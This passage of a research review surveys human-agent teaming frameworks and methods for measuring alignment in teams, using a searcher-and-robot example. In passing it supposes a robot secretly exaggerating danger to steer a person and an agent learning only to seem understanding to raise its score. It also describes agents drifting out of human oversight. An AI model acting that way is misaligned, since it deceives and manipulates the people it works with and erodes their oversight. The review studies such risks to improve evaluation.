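Klein and colleagues also point out that making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable. If the robot keeps adjusting to the searcher, the searcher has less reason to learn its habits, because they may soon change. Signals also take time and attention, so team members have to limit the effort they spend on coordination.

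*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) developed these ideas into a method for designing robots. Its basic unit is a relationship between team members who share an activity. Some relationships are "hard", because a member cannot do the job alone, as when a robot cannot open a door. Others are "soft", because help is useful but not essential, as when someone warns a teammate about a loose step. Meeting one need can create another. For example, a guide dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

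Each relationship may need three things:

- **Observability:** members can see the relevant parts of each other's state and knowledge.
- **Predictability:** members can anticipate each other well enough to plan their own actions.
- **Directability:** members can influence each other, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply in both directions, and designers should aim for enough of each, not as much as possible. They work out how much is enough by filling in a table of what each step of the task requires, who could do it and who could help. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier robot that could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could help only if they could see the obstacle, the robot asked before going ahead, and the answer changed what it did. To meet these needs, the designer had the robot send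 a photograph and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot in disaster tasks. Their team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The result cannot show how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in their engineers and software.

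Their account of one failed automation is more informative. They recorded the movements for picking up a hose so that the robot could replay them. This often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator no longer had a chance to check it. They then made the replay pause before each step and display the next movement. The operator could now see and predict what the robot would do, but still had to abandon the whole sequence if something went wrong. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the competition's five hose runs, 8 of 50 recorded sequences failed, and the team recovered from all eight. This was one team's experience with its own software, but it suggests that observability and predictability may not be enough without directability.

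In this framework, an explanation is one way to make an agent observable or predictable. Trust has a smaller role, since the table records whether a member can help, but the searcher also has to judge whether the help will come. Verhagen, in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, connects interdependence to trust by grading relationships from complete independence to required interdependence, in which neither member can do the job alone. The grade matters for trust because it affects how heavily the members rely on each other.

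### Inputs, processes and outcomes

Psychologists have traditionally explained team performance as a chain. Inputs, such as members' skills and the division of work, affect processes, such as communication, and these affect outcomes. Later versions replace processes with "mediators", which include both processes and states such as trust. The main causal claim is that inputs affect outcomes at least partly through these mediators.

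*Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review by Iftikhar and colleagues, applies a recent version of this model to 101 articles published between 2004 and 2021. The unit of analysis is the team, although most of the research paired one person with one agent. Trust is an "emergent state", meaning that it develops as members interact and varies with the context. Explanation comes before trust in the model. When an agent makes its reasoning clear, people trust it more and identify more with the group, and performance improves.

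An input can also change how people experience the work without changing the outcome. In one experiment the review describes, people either shared responsibility for coordinating all the agents or each coordinated their own set. Those who shared responsibility reported a lower workload, but performance did not differ significantly.

The model is useful for finding gaps in the research. Iftikhar and colleagues found only seven studies focused on team composition, and none on whether members felt safe speaking up. But the model can accommodate almost any finding. The review includes both a warning from Johnson and others that giving agents more autonomy can harm a team if designers neglect interdependence, and a finding that teams with adaptive agents did better than teams with static ones, particularly in changing conditions. The searcher's robot adapted by following the heat, but the model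 gives no basis for predicting whether this would help or harm the team.

### Situation awareness when the agent keeps changing

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) organises the same subjects around team situation awareness, the members' shared understanding of current and coming events. It considers teams of one person and one agent. According to the paper, people's attitudes towards AI affect what they notice, explanations help them understand what they notice and, to a lesser extent, anticipate what comes next, and trust keeps the person and the agent exchanging information.

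The traditional claim is that teammates coordinate better over time because they compare what they expected with what happened and correct their expectations. Lou and colleagues argue that this process can fail with an agent whose plans, outputs and objectives keep changing. For example, if the searcher has to see six of the robot's choices to learn its rule for ordering buildings, but the rule changes after every five, the searcher will never learn a rule before it changes, however long they work together.

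Interaction could even drive the two further apart. Suppose the robot goes to the hottest buildings first, and the searcher follows because the scans are there. If the robot takes this as evidence that the searcher prefers hot buildings, it will favour them more strongly. The searcher will then have even more reason to follow, and the robot will become more confident in its mistaken inference.

Lou and colleagues define "projection congruence" as how far a person and an agent expect similar futures and weigh competing objectives similarly. They also warn of "oversight decoupling", in which people understand the current situation but lose control of how the agent makes decisions. For example, the searcher might approve each building on the robot's map without realising that the robot now prioritises finishing the street over finding survivors. Lou and colleagues therefore want teams to have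 set points at which people can pause the agent or take back authority. Their article is a commentary that proposes research questions and does not test these claims.

### Teams that develop in phases

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* reviewed 133 empirical studies and objects that models built on inputs and outcomes usually treat a team as fixed. It adapts a theory of human teams by Kozlowski and others, in which a team develops through four phases:

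| Phase | Aim | Signs of success |
|---|---|---|
| Team formation | Members identify with the team | They accept the team and its goals |
| Task and role development | Members learn their own jobs | They keep to their roles and perform them well |
| Team development | Members learn to work together | They share mental models and back each other up |
| Team improvement | The team learns to handle new conditions | It adapts and stays together |

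The review analyzes a team over its whole life and counts a pair as a team. In each phase, members set goals, act and evaluate the results, and this cycle moves the team forward. The review places trust mainly under team development. Explanation has no phase of its own, and the review treats an agent's ability to explain itself as one of the agent's design characteristics.

Most of the 133 studies concern the two middle phases, so there is little evidence about how teams form or change over the long term. The phases need not follow a fixed order, and a team can return to an earlier one. This flexibility is realistic, but it makes the framework hard to refute, since a team that seems to skip a phase or go backwards does not contradict it.

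### From the pair to the organisation

*Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams* (Prada, Homan and van Kleef, 2024) keeps the chain of inputs, processes and outputs but adds feedback from outputs to inputs. It also separates four levels: the individual, the relationship between two members, the team and the organisation. It focuses on teams of more than two, where trusting each member differs from trusting the team. For example, a searcher might trust both the robot and a second searcher, but not trust the three of them to divide a street sensibly.

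Prada and colleagues argue that trust in a team should depend more on how it allocates work, makes decisions and handles leadership than on the qualities of its members. They cite evidence that a team's collective intelligence also depends more on its social processes than on its members' intelligence. Explanation could contribute to information exchange and shared mental models, though their framework does not treat it separately.

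A study of one pair would miss causes at the organisational level. A fire service might reward robots for covering as many buildings as possible, or share one robot among several teams. Either policy could change the robot's search order, even if the robot and the searcher understood each other well.

### Five diagnoses of one failure

People using these frameworks would investigate the searcher's case differently:

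| Framework | Likely cause | What to measure | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | The searcher could not see, predict or alter the new order | How often the searcher arrives before the scan, and whether they can correct the order | Announce changes and let the searcher reject them |
| Inputs and outcomes | Poor information sharing lowered trust | Information sharing, trust and use of the robot | Improve communication, or change who sets the order |
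| Team situation awareness | The two expected different next steps, perhaps because their priorities differed | Each member's expected order and priorities, repeatedly | Share plans and set points for review |
| Team phases | The pair had not settled their roles or learned to coordinate | Roles, coordination and adaptability over time | Agree on roles, or practise changes of plan |
| Multiple levels | A personal, team or organisational problem led to the change | The same events across searchers, teams and robots | Change the robot, the team's rules or the service's incentives |

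All five diagnoses treat the searcher's decision to work alone as a failure, but it may have been right. Suppose a scan that is ready when the searcher arrives saves 0.5 units of loss, while arriving before the scan costs 1 unit because of the delay. If the searcher arrives first at a share u of the buildings, the robot is worth using only when:

0.5 × (1 − u) > 1 × u, so u < 1/3

If the searcher expects to arrive first at half the remaining buildings, they should leave the robot behind. Now suppose the robot announces each change, so the searcher can visit another building while waiting. If this reduces the cost of a missing scan to 0.2, the robot is worth using when:

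0.5 × (1 − u) > 0.2 × u, so u < 0.71

The searcher should use the robot again, even though their trust in its estimates of danger has not changed. A study that measured only trust could miss why the announcements worked.

### Different predictions or different labels

Some differences between these frameworks are mostly differences in labels. The inputs-and-outcomes review places shared mental models in an overlap between team composition and mediators, the phase framework treats them as a sign of team development, and the multi-level framework treats them as a process. The choice of category does not change what anyone should expect to happen. Similarly, observability overlaps heavily with perceiving a situation, and predictability with projecting what will happen next.

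Directability is different, because a searcher may know where the robot is going and still be unable to stop it. An experiment could test how much this matters by randomly assigning each searcher one of four robots. The first changes its search order silently, the second announces the change, the third announces it and gives a reason, and the fourth announces it and lets the searcher reject it.

The interdependence framework implies that the robot that accepts corrections should help most when the searcher knows something the robot does not, such as that a staircase has collapsed. The traditional account of team situation awareness gives less reason to expect this advantage if searchers can predict all the announcing robots equally well. Lou and colleagues add authority to awareness, so their version would also predict an advantage for the robot that accepts corrections, nearly the same prediction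 as coactive design makes.

The same experiment could test whether trust is the mediator. If announcements increase use of the robot only among searchers whose trust also rises, that would fit the idea that communication increases use by raising trust. If use rises just as much among searchers whose trust stays the same, they are probably using the robot more because surprises delay them less. Both could happen at once, so the experiment would need to measure trust and delays separately.

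The phase framework gives another reason to repeat the experiment with new and established pairs, but it does not clearly predict which would react worse. A searcher in an established pair might see an unexpected move as a sensible adaptation, or find it more disturbing after relying on a routine. The multi-level framework makes a clearer prediction if a dispatcher is changing the order. Letting the searcher correct the robot should then help little if the dispatcher can overrule the correction, and the same problem should appear with other robots under that dispatcher.

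Coactive design is the most useful of the five for building a robot, because it connects a particular need to something a designer can change. It is less useful for explaining resentment, status or an employer's incentives. The inputs-and-outcomes and multi-level frameworks work better as checklists of possible causes, and Prada and colleagues present theirs partly as a tool for mapping research. Lou and colleagues make the boldest claim when they suggest that repeated updating can make a team less aligned. An experiment could test this by comparing robots whose rules stay the same with robots whose rules change, and measuring whether the searcher's predictions get better or worse over many sessions.

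### An agent's features and a team's behaviour

All these frameworks make it easy to mistake a feature of an agent for a property of the team. A screen that displays a robot's plan is a transparency feature, but it improves the team's coordination only if the searcher uses it to coordinate. A robot that stores a list of who knows what does not give the team a working transactive memory if nobody consults it or keeps it up to date.

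Showing a team-level effect therefore requires further evidence that the feature works under the conditions the team faces, that members act differently because of it, and that the team does better than a comparable team without it. Of the 68 empirical articles in Iftikhar and colleagues' review, 17 concerned implementations and prototypes. Such work can show that a feature is possible, but not, by itself, that it improves a team.

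The decision tree in the Minecraft study and the display of the fetcher's beliefs both worked, but neither made teams significantly faster. These results do not prove that transparency is useless, but the researchers could easily have missed them if they had checked only that the features worked.

The reverse inference can also fail. A team may coordinate well because its human members have learned to work around a poor agent, as Carroll and colleagues suspected some people did when playing Overcooked with self-play agents. If the searcher's team improves after the robot starts announcing its changes, the announcements may have caused the improvement, or the searcher may have learned to check where the robot is before walking to the next door. Turning the announcements off for some randomly chosen shifts would help to distinguish these explanations.

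## Measuring alignment in human-agent teams

A trial that turns a robot's announcements off for some shifts needs a measure of whether the team got better or worse. Researchers could time the searches, ask the searcher how much they trust the robot, or count how often it recommends what the searcher would want. These measures can point in different directions. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* groups metrics by whether they describe the person, the machine or the team. Alignment is a relation between members, so it helps to group them by aspect instead:

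| Aspect | Common method | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Compare weights, or the choices they lead to | Disagreements in situations outside the test |
| Shared understanding | Pause the task and ask what is happening | Whether members act on what they know |
| Trust and reliance | Questionnaires, or records of checks and overrides | Why someone relied on the agent |
| Perceived alignment | Ratings by people who have watched or used the agent | Misalignment that people cannot see |
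| Processes and outcomes | Activity logs and task scores | Whose goals the score reflects |

### Comparing weights and choices

Two of Sanneman and Shah's four tests ask a person directly about an agent's priorities. In the other two, the person picks the best of several courses of action, which gives a percentage of correct choices, or demonstrates the best one. The score for a demonstration is:

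score = 1 − (best possible reward − reward of the demonstration) / best possible reward

In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four such measures with people and used factor analysis to find groups of measures that rise and fall together. The analysis found two components, feature alignment (how similar the person's considerations and weights are to the agent's) and policy alignment (how similar their policies are).

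A test can easily show aligned policies without aligned weights, or the reverse. A searcher with a safety weight of 0.5 waits for protective equipment where the chance of a threat is above 0.4, and a robot with a weight of 0.7 waits where it is above 0.17. If every building in the test has a chance of 0.1 or 0.6, they make the same choice every time, so their policies look perfectly aligned. The test needs buildings with a chance between 0.17 and 0.4 to reveal the difference. Conversely, weights of 0.5 and 0.55 are almost identical but lead to different choices wherever the chance is between 0.33 and 0.4. On a street where most buildings fall in that range, the robot would usually give the searcher the wrong advice.

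The demonstration score also makes sense only when rewards are positive, and in the searcher's task they are negative. If the best choice earns −1.5 and the person demonstrates one that earns −2, the formula gives 1.33, which is better than perfect. Adding 5 points for each building cleared changes the score to 0.86, and adding 10 changes it to 0.94. Scores are therefore comparable only within one task.

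*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which a robot is exactly aligned with a person if every policy that is best under its reward function is also best under theirs. A robot whose reward is always zero could happen to do what the person wants, but it fails this standard because every other policy is equally good under its reward. Bhat and colleagues add that matching reward functions guarantees alignment in their search task only because the person and the robot choose from the same actions, and that matching is not enough when they do separate jobs.

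Alignment scores can also help people design agents. In a user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants chose reward functions that improved the agent's policy 65% of the time when they saw only the candidate functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw an alignment score. A common complaint was that the score was not enough by itself.

### Checking an agent before it starts work

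All these tests require the agent to act or the person to answer questions about it. The November 2026 proposal *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* would instead assess AI members of software teams from their written specifications. It takes some candidate metrics from software architecture, such as coupling (how much the parts of a program depend on each other) and cohesion (how well the contents of each part belong together). Applied to agents, these might show whether an agent's job is too broad or too narrow. Other criteria, drawn from research on human-computer interaction, include whether it is clear what information the agent needs, when it may act alone, and how people can trace its errors.

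The proposal is to write a team's rules in a form that a program can check. For example, a tool might flag an agent whose instructions let it approve its own code when the team requires a second reviewer. The plan includes testing whether high scores predict good collaboration, but there are no results yet. Even a perfect score would not show that the agent follows its instructions.

### Pausing the task

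The classic way to measure situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995, is to freeze a simulated task at unpredictable moments, blank the screens, and ask questions whose answers the simulator has recorded. Researchers might ask the searcher which walls the robot has scanned (perception), why its estimate has just risen (comprehension), and which building it will visit next (projection). They can often get the robot's answers from its records.

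A team needs separate scores for accuracy and agreement. Suppose the searcher and the robot each get eight of ten yes-or-no questions right. They agree on all ten answers if they miss the same two questions, but on only six if they miss different ones. In the second case they agree less, but for each mistake, one member has the information to correct it.

Pauses interrupt the work and are impossible during a real rescue, and people may start to memorise whatever they expect to be asked about. Researchers can instead ask questions over the radio while work continues, but a slow answer may then mean that the searcher is busy rather than unaware. One measure of understanding also cannot substitute for another. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes experiments with NeoCITIES, an emergency management simulation, in which teams that included an AI had better situation awareness but all-human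 teams had better team cognition.

### Trust ratings and overrides

Trust questionnaires often combine several attitudes. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses one for comparison that has separate parts on the system's reliability, its predictability, its developers' intentions and the person's general tendency to trust, which would be the same for any robot. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that existing questionnaires, developed for trust in people or in automation, may miss what is particular to human-agent teams.

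Behaviour is more direct evidence of reliance, but counting overrides can mislead. Suppose a robot judges 100 buildings, 80 of them correctly, and three searchers each follow or reverse each judgement.

| Searcher | Overrides | Overrides where the robot was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides at random | 20 | 4 | 68 |
| Overrides selectively | 20 | 15 | 90 |

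The last two both override the robot exactly as often as it makes mistakes, but only the selective searcher relies on it appropriately. Researchers therefore have to count overrides separately for cases where the agent is right and cases where it is wrong, and include enough cases where it is wrong.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed data from 1,621 people who worked alone or received fixed advice from an AI. On some tasks, people differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. People with advice did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. Whether a deferential person looks like a good collaborator therefore depends on how often the AI in the experiment is right.

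### The Perceived Value Alignment Scale

Researchers had to write their own questions to measure how aligned an agent seemed to its users until October 2026, when Hegemann and colleagues published the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. They define perceived alignment as how closely a person who has interacted with an agent and observed its behaviour thinks its values, goals and preferences match their own. The definition builds on McKinlay and colleagues' account of those three concepts.

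The researchers collected 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires, reduced them to 274, and kept the 106 that seven experts rated most relevant. Then 607 people each saw one of six scenarios, involving agents such as a self-driving car, a household robot and a travel chatbot, and rated their agreement with all 106 statements. After removing careless responses, the researchers analysed the remaining 518. Factor analysis reduced the statements to 15, in two groups, and a test with a separate sample of 259 people reduced them to 13.

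The table paraphrases the items. An asterisk marks the six in the short form.

| Value understanding (8 items) | Value manifestation (5 items, reverse-scored) |
|---|---|
| It understands how its actions affect me* | It prefers a different outcome from mine* |
| It understands the world around us* | I reject the action it prefers* |
| It knows why I prefer an action* | It led me away from what I wanted* |
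| It grasps the meaning of our interaction | Its interpretation of my input disappointed me |
| It understands things as a person would | The result did not match my aim |
| It can see things from my position | |
| Its identity is similar to mine | |
| It realised that we approached the goal differently | |

People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the manifestation items, a rating of x becomes 6 − x, so that a high score means more perceived alignment. Each factor's score is the average of its items, and the overall score is the average of the two factors. If a searcher's ratings give a robot 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation, the overall score is 3, the same as for a robot with 3 on both. But the first robot seems to understand what the searcher wants and fails to do it, which is a different problem to fix. Hegemann and colleagues therefore recommend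 reporting both factors.

They tested the scale in several ways:

| Test | Understanding | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency (α, maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with trust | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Correlation with finding the system creepy | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| Correlation with interest in technology | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Careful car compared with risky car | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Right city compared with wrong city | 0.45 | 0.96 |

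The last two rows give differences measured in standard deviations, from a combined sample of 658 people. In one scenario, a car either waited for oncoming traffic before turning left or took a risk. In the other, a travel agent either planned a budget trip to London, England, or chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. These scenarios changed the agents' visible behavior, so the scale should show larger differences in manifestation, as it does here. The scale overlapped most with trust in a system's reliability, at 0.76 on an index where a value above 0.85 would suggest that two scales measure the same thing.

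Scores on the short form correlate at 0.96 with scores on the full scale. However, Hegemann and colleagues evaluated the short form on the same responses they had used to choose its items. Understanding scores on the short form also no longer differed significantly between the two cars (p = 0.076).

The evidence for two separate factors is weaker than the reliability tests suggest. Two standard statistical criteria pointed to six or eight factors, and the researchers chose two by inspecting a graph. Also, all the manifestation items are complaints and all the understanding items are compliments, so someone who tends to agree with any statement will score high on one factor and low on the other. The split may partly reflect this difference in wording, which researchers could check by rewriting half the items in each set in the opposite direction.

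The main limitation is that participants watched videos or read conversations instead of working with the agents. The scale records what people conclude from behaviour they can see, so a robot could score well after secretly exaggerating the danger to make a searcher wait, or badly after giving sound advice that led to an unnecessary wait. Ratings and performance have differed in experiments where people did work with agents, such as the Minecraft study, in which people preferred an agent that did not speed them up. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn only to seem understanding. The scale has no norms yet, so a score of 3.8 can be interpreted only by comparison with another agent or condition. All the participants were English speakers from the US and the UK.

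### Separating teamwork from results

A team can finish a task despite poor teamwork, so some benchmarks score task success and collaboration separately. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 101 command-line tasks, such as processing data. In one version, the agent received complete instructions at the start. In the other, a scripted user supplied information gradually, changed requirements and decided what to authorise. The overall success rate was almost the same in both versions, but agents with identical success rates could differ sharply in how they collaborated. Agents were weakest at accepting changes of direction, disclosing their limits and respecting safety boundaries.

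Liu and colleagues score agents by multiplying task success by collaboration quality, and the best agent reached only 37.6%. An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every applicable requirement, and gets credit for that type of scenario only if it passes at least 75% of the time. *HAS-Bench* (2026) uses more gradual measures, including the quality of an agent's clarifying questions, how well it uses feedback and how often a person has to intervene.

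Poor teamwork can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which runs each of its 240 tasks three ways. The model first works alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and then in a team where a scripted teammate causes a problem, such as withholding a fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. Only tasks that the model can solve alone count. All 19 models scored 20 to 47 points lower when a teammate caused problems. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct, but only 45% of the tests of bringing an upset colleague back into the work.

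In the benchmark's negotiations, the leading models fully passed only 14% of tests, mostly because they gave in to a teammate's demands. Yet their agreements kept most of the value available to the two sides together. Whether this is poor teamwork depends on whether one scores the process or the result. A good result also doesn't necessarily make people want an agent as a partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) studied 241 people who played the card game Hanabi with different agents. The team's final score predicted their preferences less well than other measures did, such as how varied an agent's actions were.

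### What each member can do alone

To show complementarity, researchers have to measure how well the person and the agent each do alone, and the agent's solo score can decide the result. Riedl and Weidmann's main analysis covers 667 people who answered questions alone and then with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. But Kong and colleagues, who analysed part of the same dataset, put GPT-4o's solo score at 88.4%, slightly above the score of the people who used it.

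The two analyses cover different cases, but a gap of 17 points is enough to reverse the conclusion. The gap may arise because models tend to do worse when they must answer immediately than when they can write out their reasoning, as they do in conversation. If the 71% is too low for this reason, Riedl and Weidmann's evidence that people gained even on questions the AI could not solve alone is also weaker. A fair baseline lets the agent work alone the same way it works in the team.

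Both baselines should also include any tools that the team has. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model decided how much stock to order, separately and as a team. Each solo condition included the same conventional planning program that the team used, so the program alone cannot explain the team's advantage of about 10% over the better solo condition.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that people's abilities to work alone and with AI are related but distinct, so the people who perform best alone do not always perform best with an AI. To separate these abilities, a study should have each participant work both alone and with the agent. Evaluations also need many different problems. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions in the fixed-advice data as a sample from a larger set, the team's advantage over its better member no longer held up on logical reasoning.

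Human-agent teams can also be compared with pairs of people. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) does this for how people and agents choose targets and move in a herding game. The comparison shows whether an agent coordinates as people do, which may not be the best way.

### Choosing a testbed

Researchers usually give up some realism to gain control over what happens.

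| Testbed | Realism | Control | Usual team size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Low | High | Two |
| Search and rescue in Minecraft | Moderate | High | Two or three |
| Simulated drone crews | Moderate to high | Fairly high | Three |
| Language-model benchmarks | Realistic tasks, scripted partners | High | Two to five |
| Live online experiments | Real conversation, short tasks | Fairly high | Flexible |
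| Workplace trials | High | Low to moderate | Existing teams or pairs |

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* rates tests in real settings 5 out of 5 for realism and simulations 3. For how easily they scale up, it rates real settings 2 and simulations 5. These ratings are the reviewers' judgements, and the categories overlap. Versions of CERTT, the best-known simulator for drone crews, appear under both simulation and emulation, the more realistic category.

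Even when the task is realistic, the agent may not be. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* notes that research on human-AI teams often relies on simple rule-based programs or on "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays the AI. These methods can show how people react to a label or a style of behaviour, but not how they cope with the mistakes a learning agent actually makes.

Recent language-model benchmarks test capable agents, but often without human participants. RealCLI uses a scripted user, and the teammates in the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark are scripts or other models. This makes the tests repeatable, but a script cannot become tired, lose trust or change its priorities. Researchers therefore still need live experiments, and new platforms make these easier to run. In *Deliberate Lab*, Qian (2025) reports that 88 experimenters used one such platform with 9,195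 participants over 12 months. In *Pairit*, Ju and Aral (2026) describe another that supports any mix of people and agents and records messages, edits and delegation. In one experiment, 2,234 people each worked with another person or an AI to make advertisements, and the researchers later tested the advertisements in a live market. Ju and Aral co-founded the company behind Pairit.

### An evaluation for one searcher and a robot

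A simulated street would suit the searcher and the robot, because the experimenters would know the true chance of a threat at every building. They would first measure each participant's priorities without the robot, by stating the chance at a series of practice buildings and asking whether to go in or wait. If p is the chance at which someone switches to waiting, their weight on safety is:

w = 4 / (4 + 10p)

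A participant who switches at 0.4 has a weight of 0.5. Suppose this participant searches 40 buildings. The chance of a threat is 0.1 at ten of them, 0.3 at 20 and 0.6 at ten, and only the robot can measure this chance. At ten of the 20 buildings with a chance of 0.3, the participant can see for certain through a window whether there is a threat, which the robot cannot do. Without a scan or a window, the participant knows only that the average chance is about 0.33, and so goes in.

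The searcher enters a first choice at each building before hearing from one of three robots, assigned at random. The matched robot uses the searcher's weight of 0.5, the mismatched robot uses 0.7, and the agreeable robot repeats the searcher's first choice. All three have the same sensors and give a recommendation without revealing their estimates. If the mismatched robot revealed its estimate, the searcher could apply their own weight and undo the mismatch.

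The table gives the expected total loss under the searcher's own weight, assuming the searcher follows the robot except where the window determines the choice.

| Condition | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Searcher alone | 56 |
| Matched robot alone | 55 |
| Mismatched robot alone | 65 |
| Searcher with agreeable robot | 56 |
| Searcher with mismatched robot | 51 |
| Searcher with matched robot | 46 |

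The searcher and the mismatched robot achieve complementarity, doing better together than either does alone, even though the robot has the wrong priorities. Complementarity therefore does not prove alignment. The difference between the last two rows is the effect of matching the weights.

Luck would easily hide that difference of 5 points, because the actual loss of a team with the matched robot would vary from street to street with a standard deviation of about 9. The researchers should therefore score each decision by its expected loss, given what the pair could have known, rather than by whether a threat happened to appear. They should also pause the task at random to test understanding, record whether people override good and bad advice, and use the full perceived alignment scale at the end. Finally, they should measure the searcher's weight again, in case the robot has changed it.

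The researchers should decide in advance which results would count against alignment. If the supposedly matched robot's recommendations at new buildings fit the searcher's priorities no better than the mismatched robot's, it has not learned those priorities. If they fit better but the teams' losses are no lower, in a study large enough to detect a 5-point difference, goal alignment did not help with this task. If the agreeable robot gets the highest ratings for perceived alignment, those ratings do not measure what the robot contributes.

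### Adding a second searcher

The first stage also identifies people with different priorities, so the researchers can pair a cautious searcher (w = 0.8) with a bolder one (w = 0.4) without assigning them weights. The two enter each building together. One robot reports the chance of a threat and lets them decide, and another averages their weights and makes a recommendation.

Comparing these robots by the pair's total loss would be misleading. In the earlier example of ten shared buildings, waiting every time, as the averaging robot advises, gives a slightly lower total loss than taking turns, but the bolder searcher bears three quarters of it. If the robot is supposed to serve both people, this uneven split should count against its alignment with the group. The researchers therefore have to score every decision under each searcher's weight.

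The group also needs more baselines: each member alone, each searcher with the robot, and the two searchers without it. A group of three people would help separate the effect of the robot from the effect of having a third member. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that, in groups of more than two, complementarity also depends on the order in which members interact, so the researchers could randomise whether the robot speaks before or after the searchers have talked. Since the two searchers influence each other, 60 participants would provide only 30 independent observations, so the study would need more people than the first stage to detect an effect of the same size.
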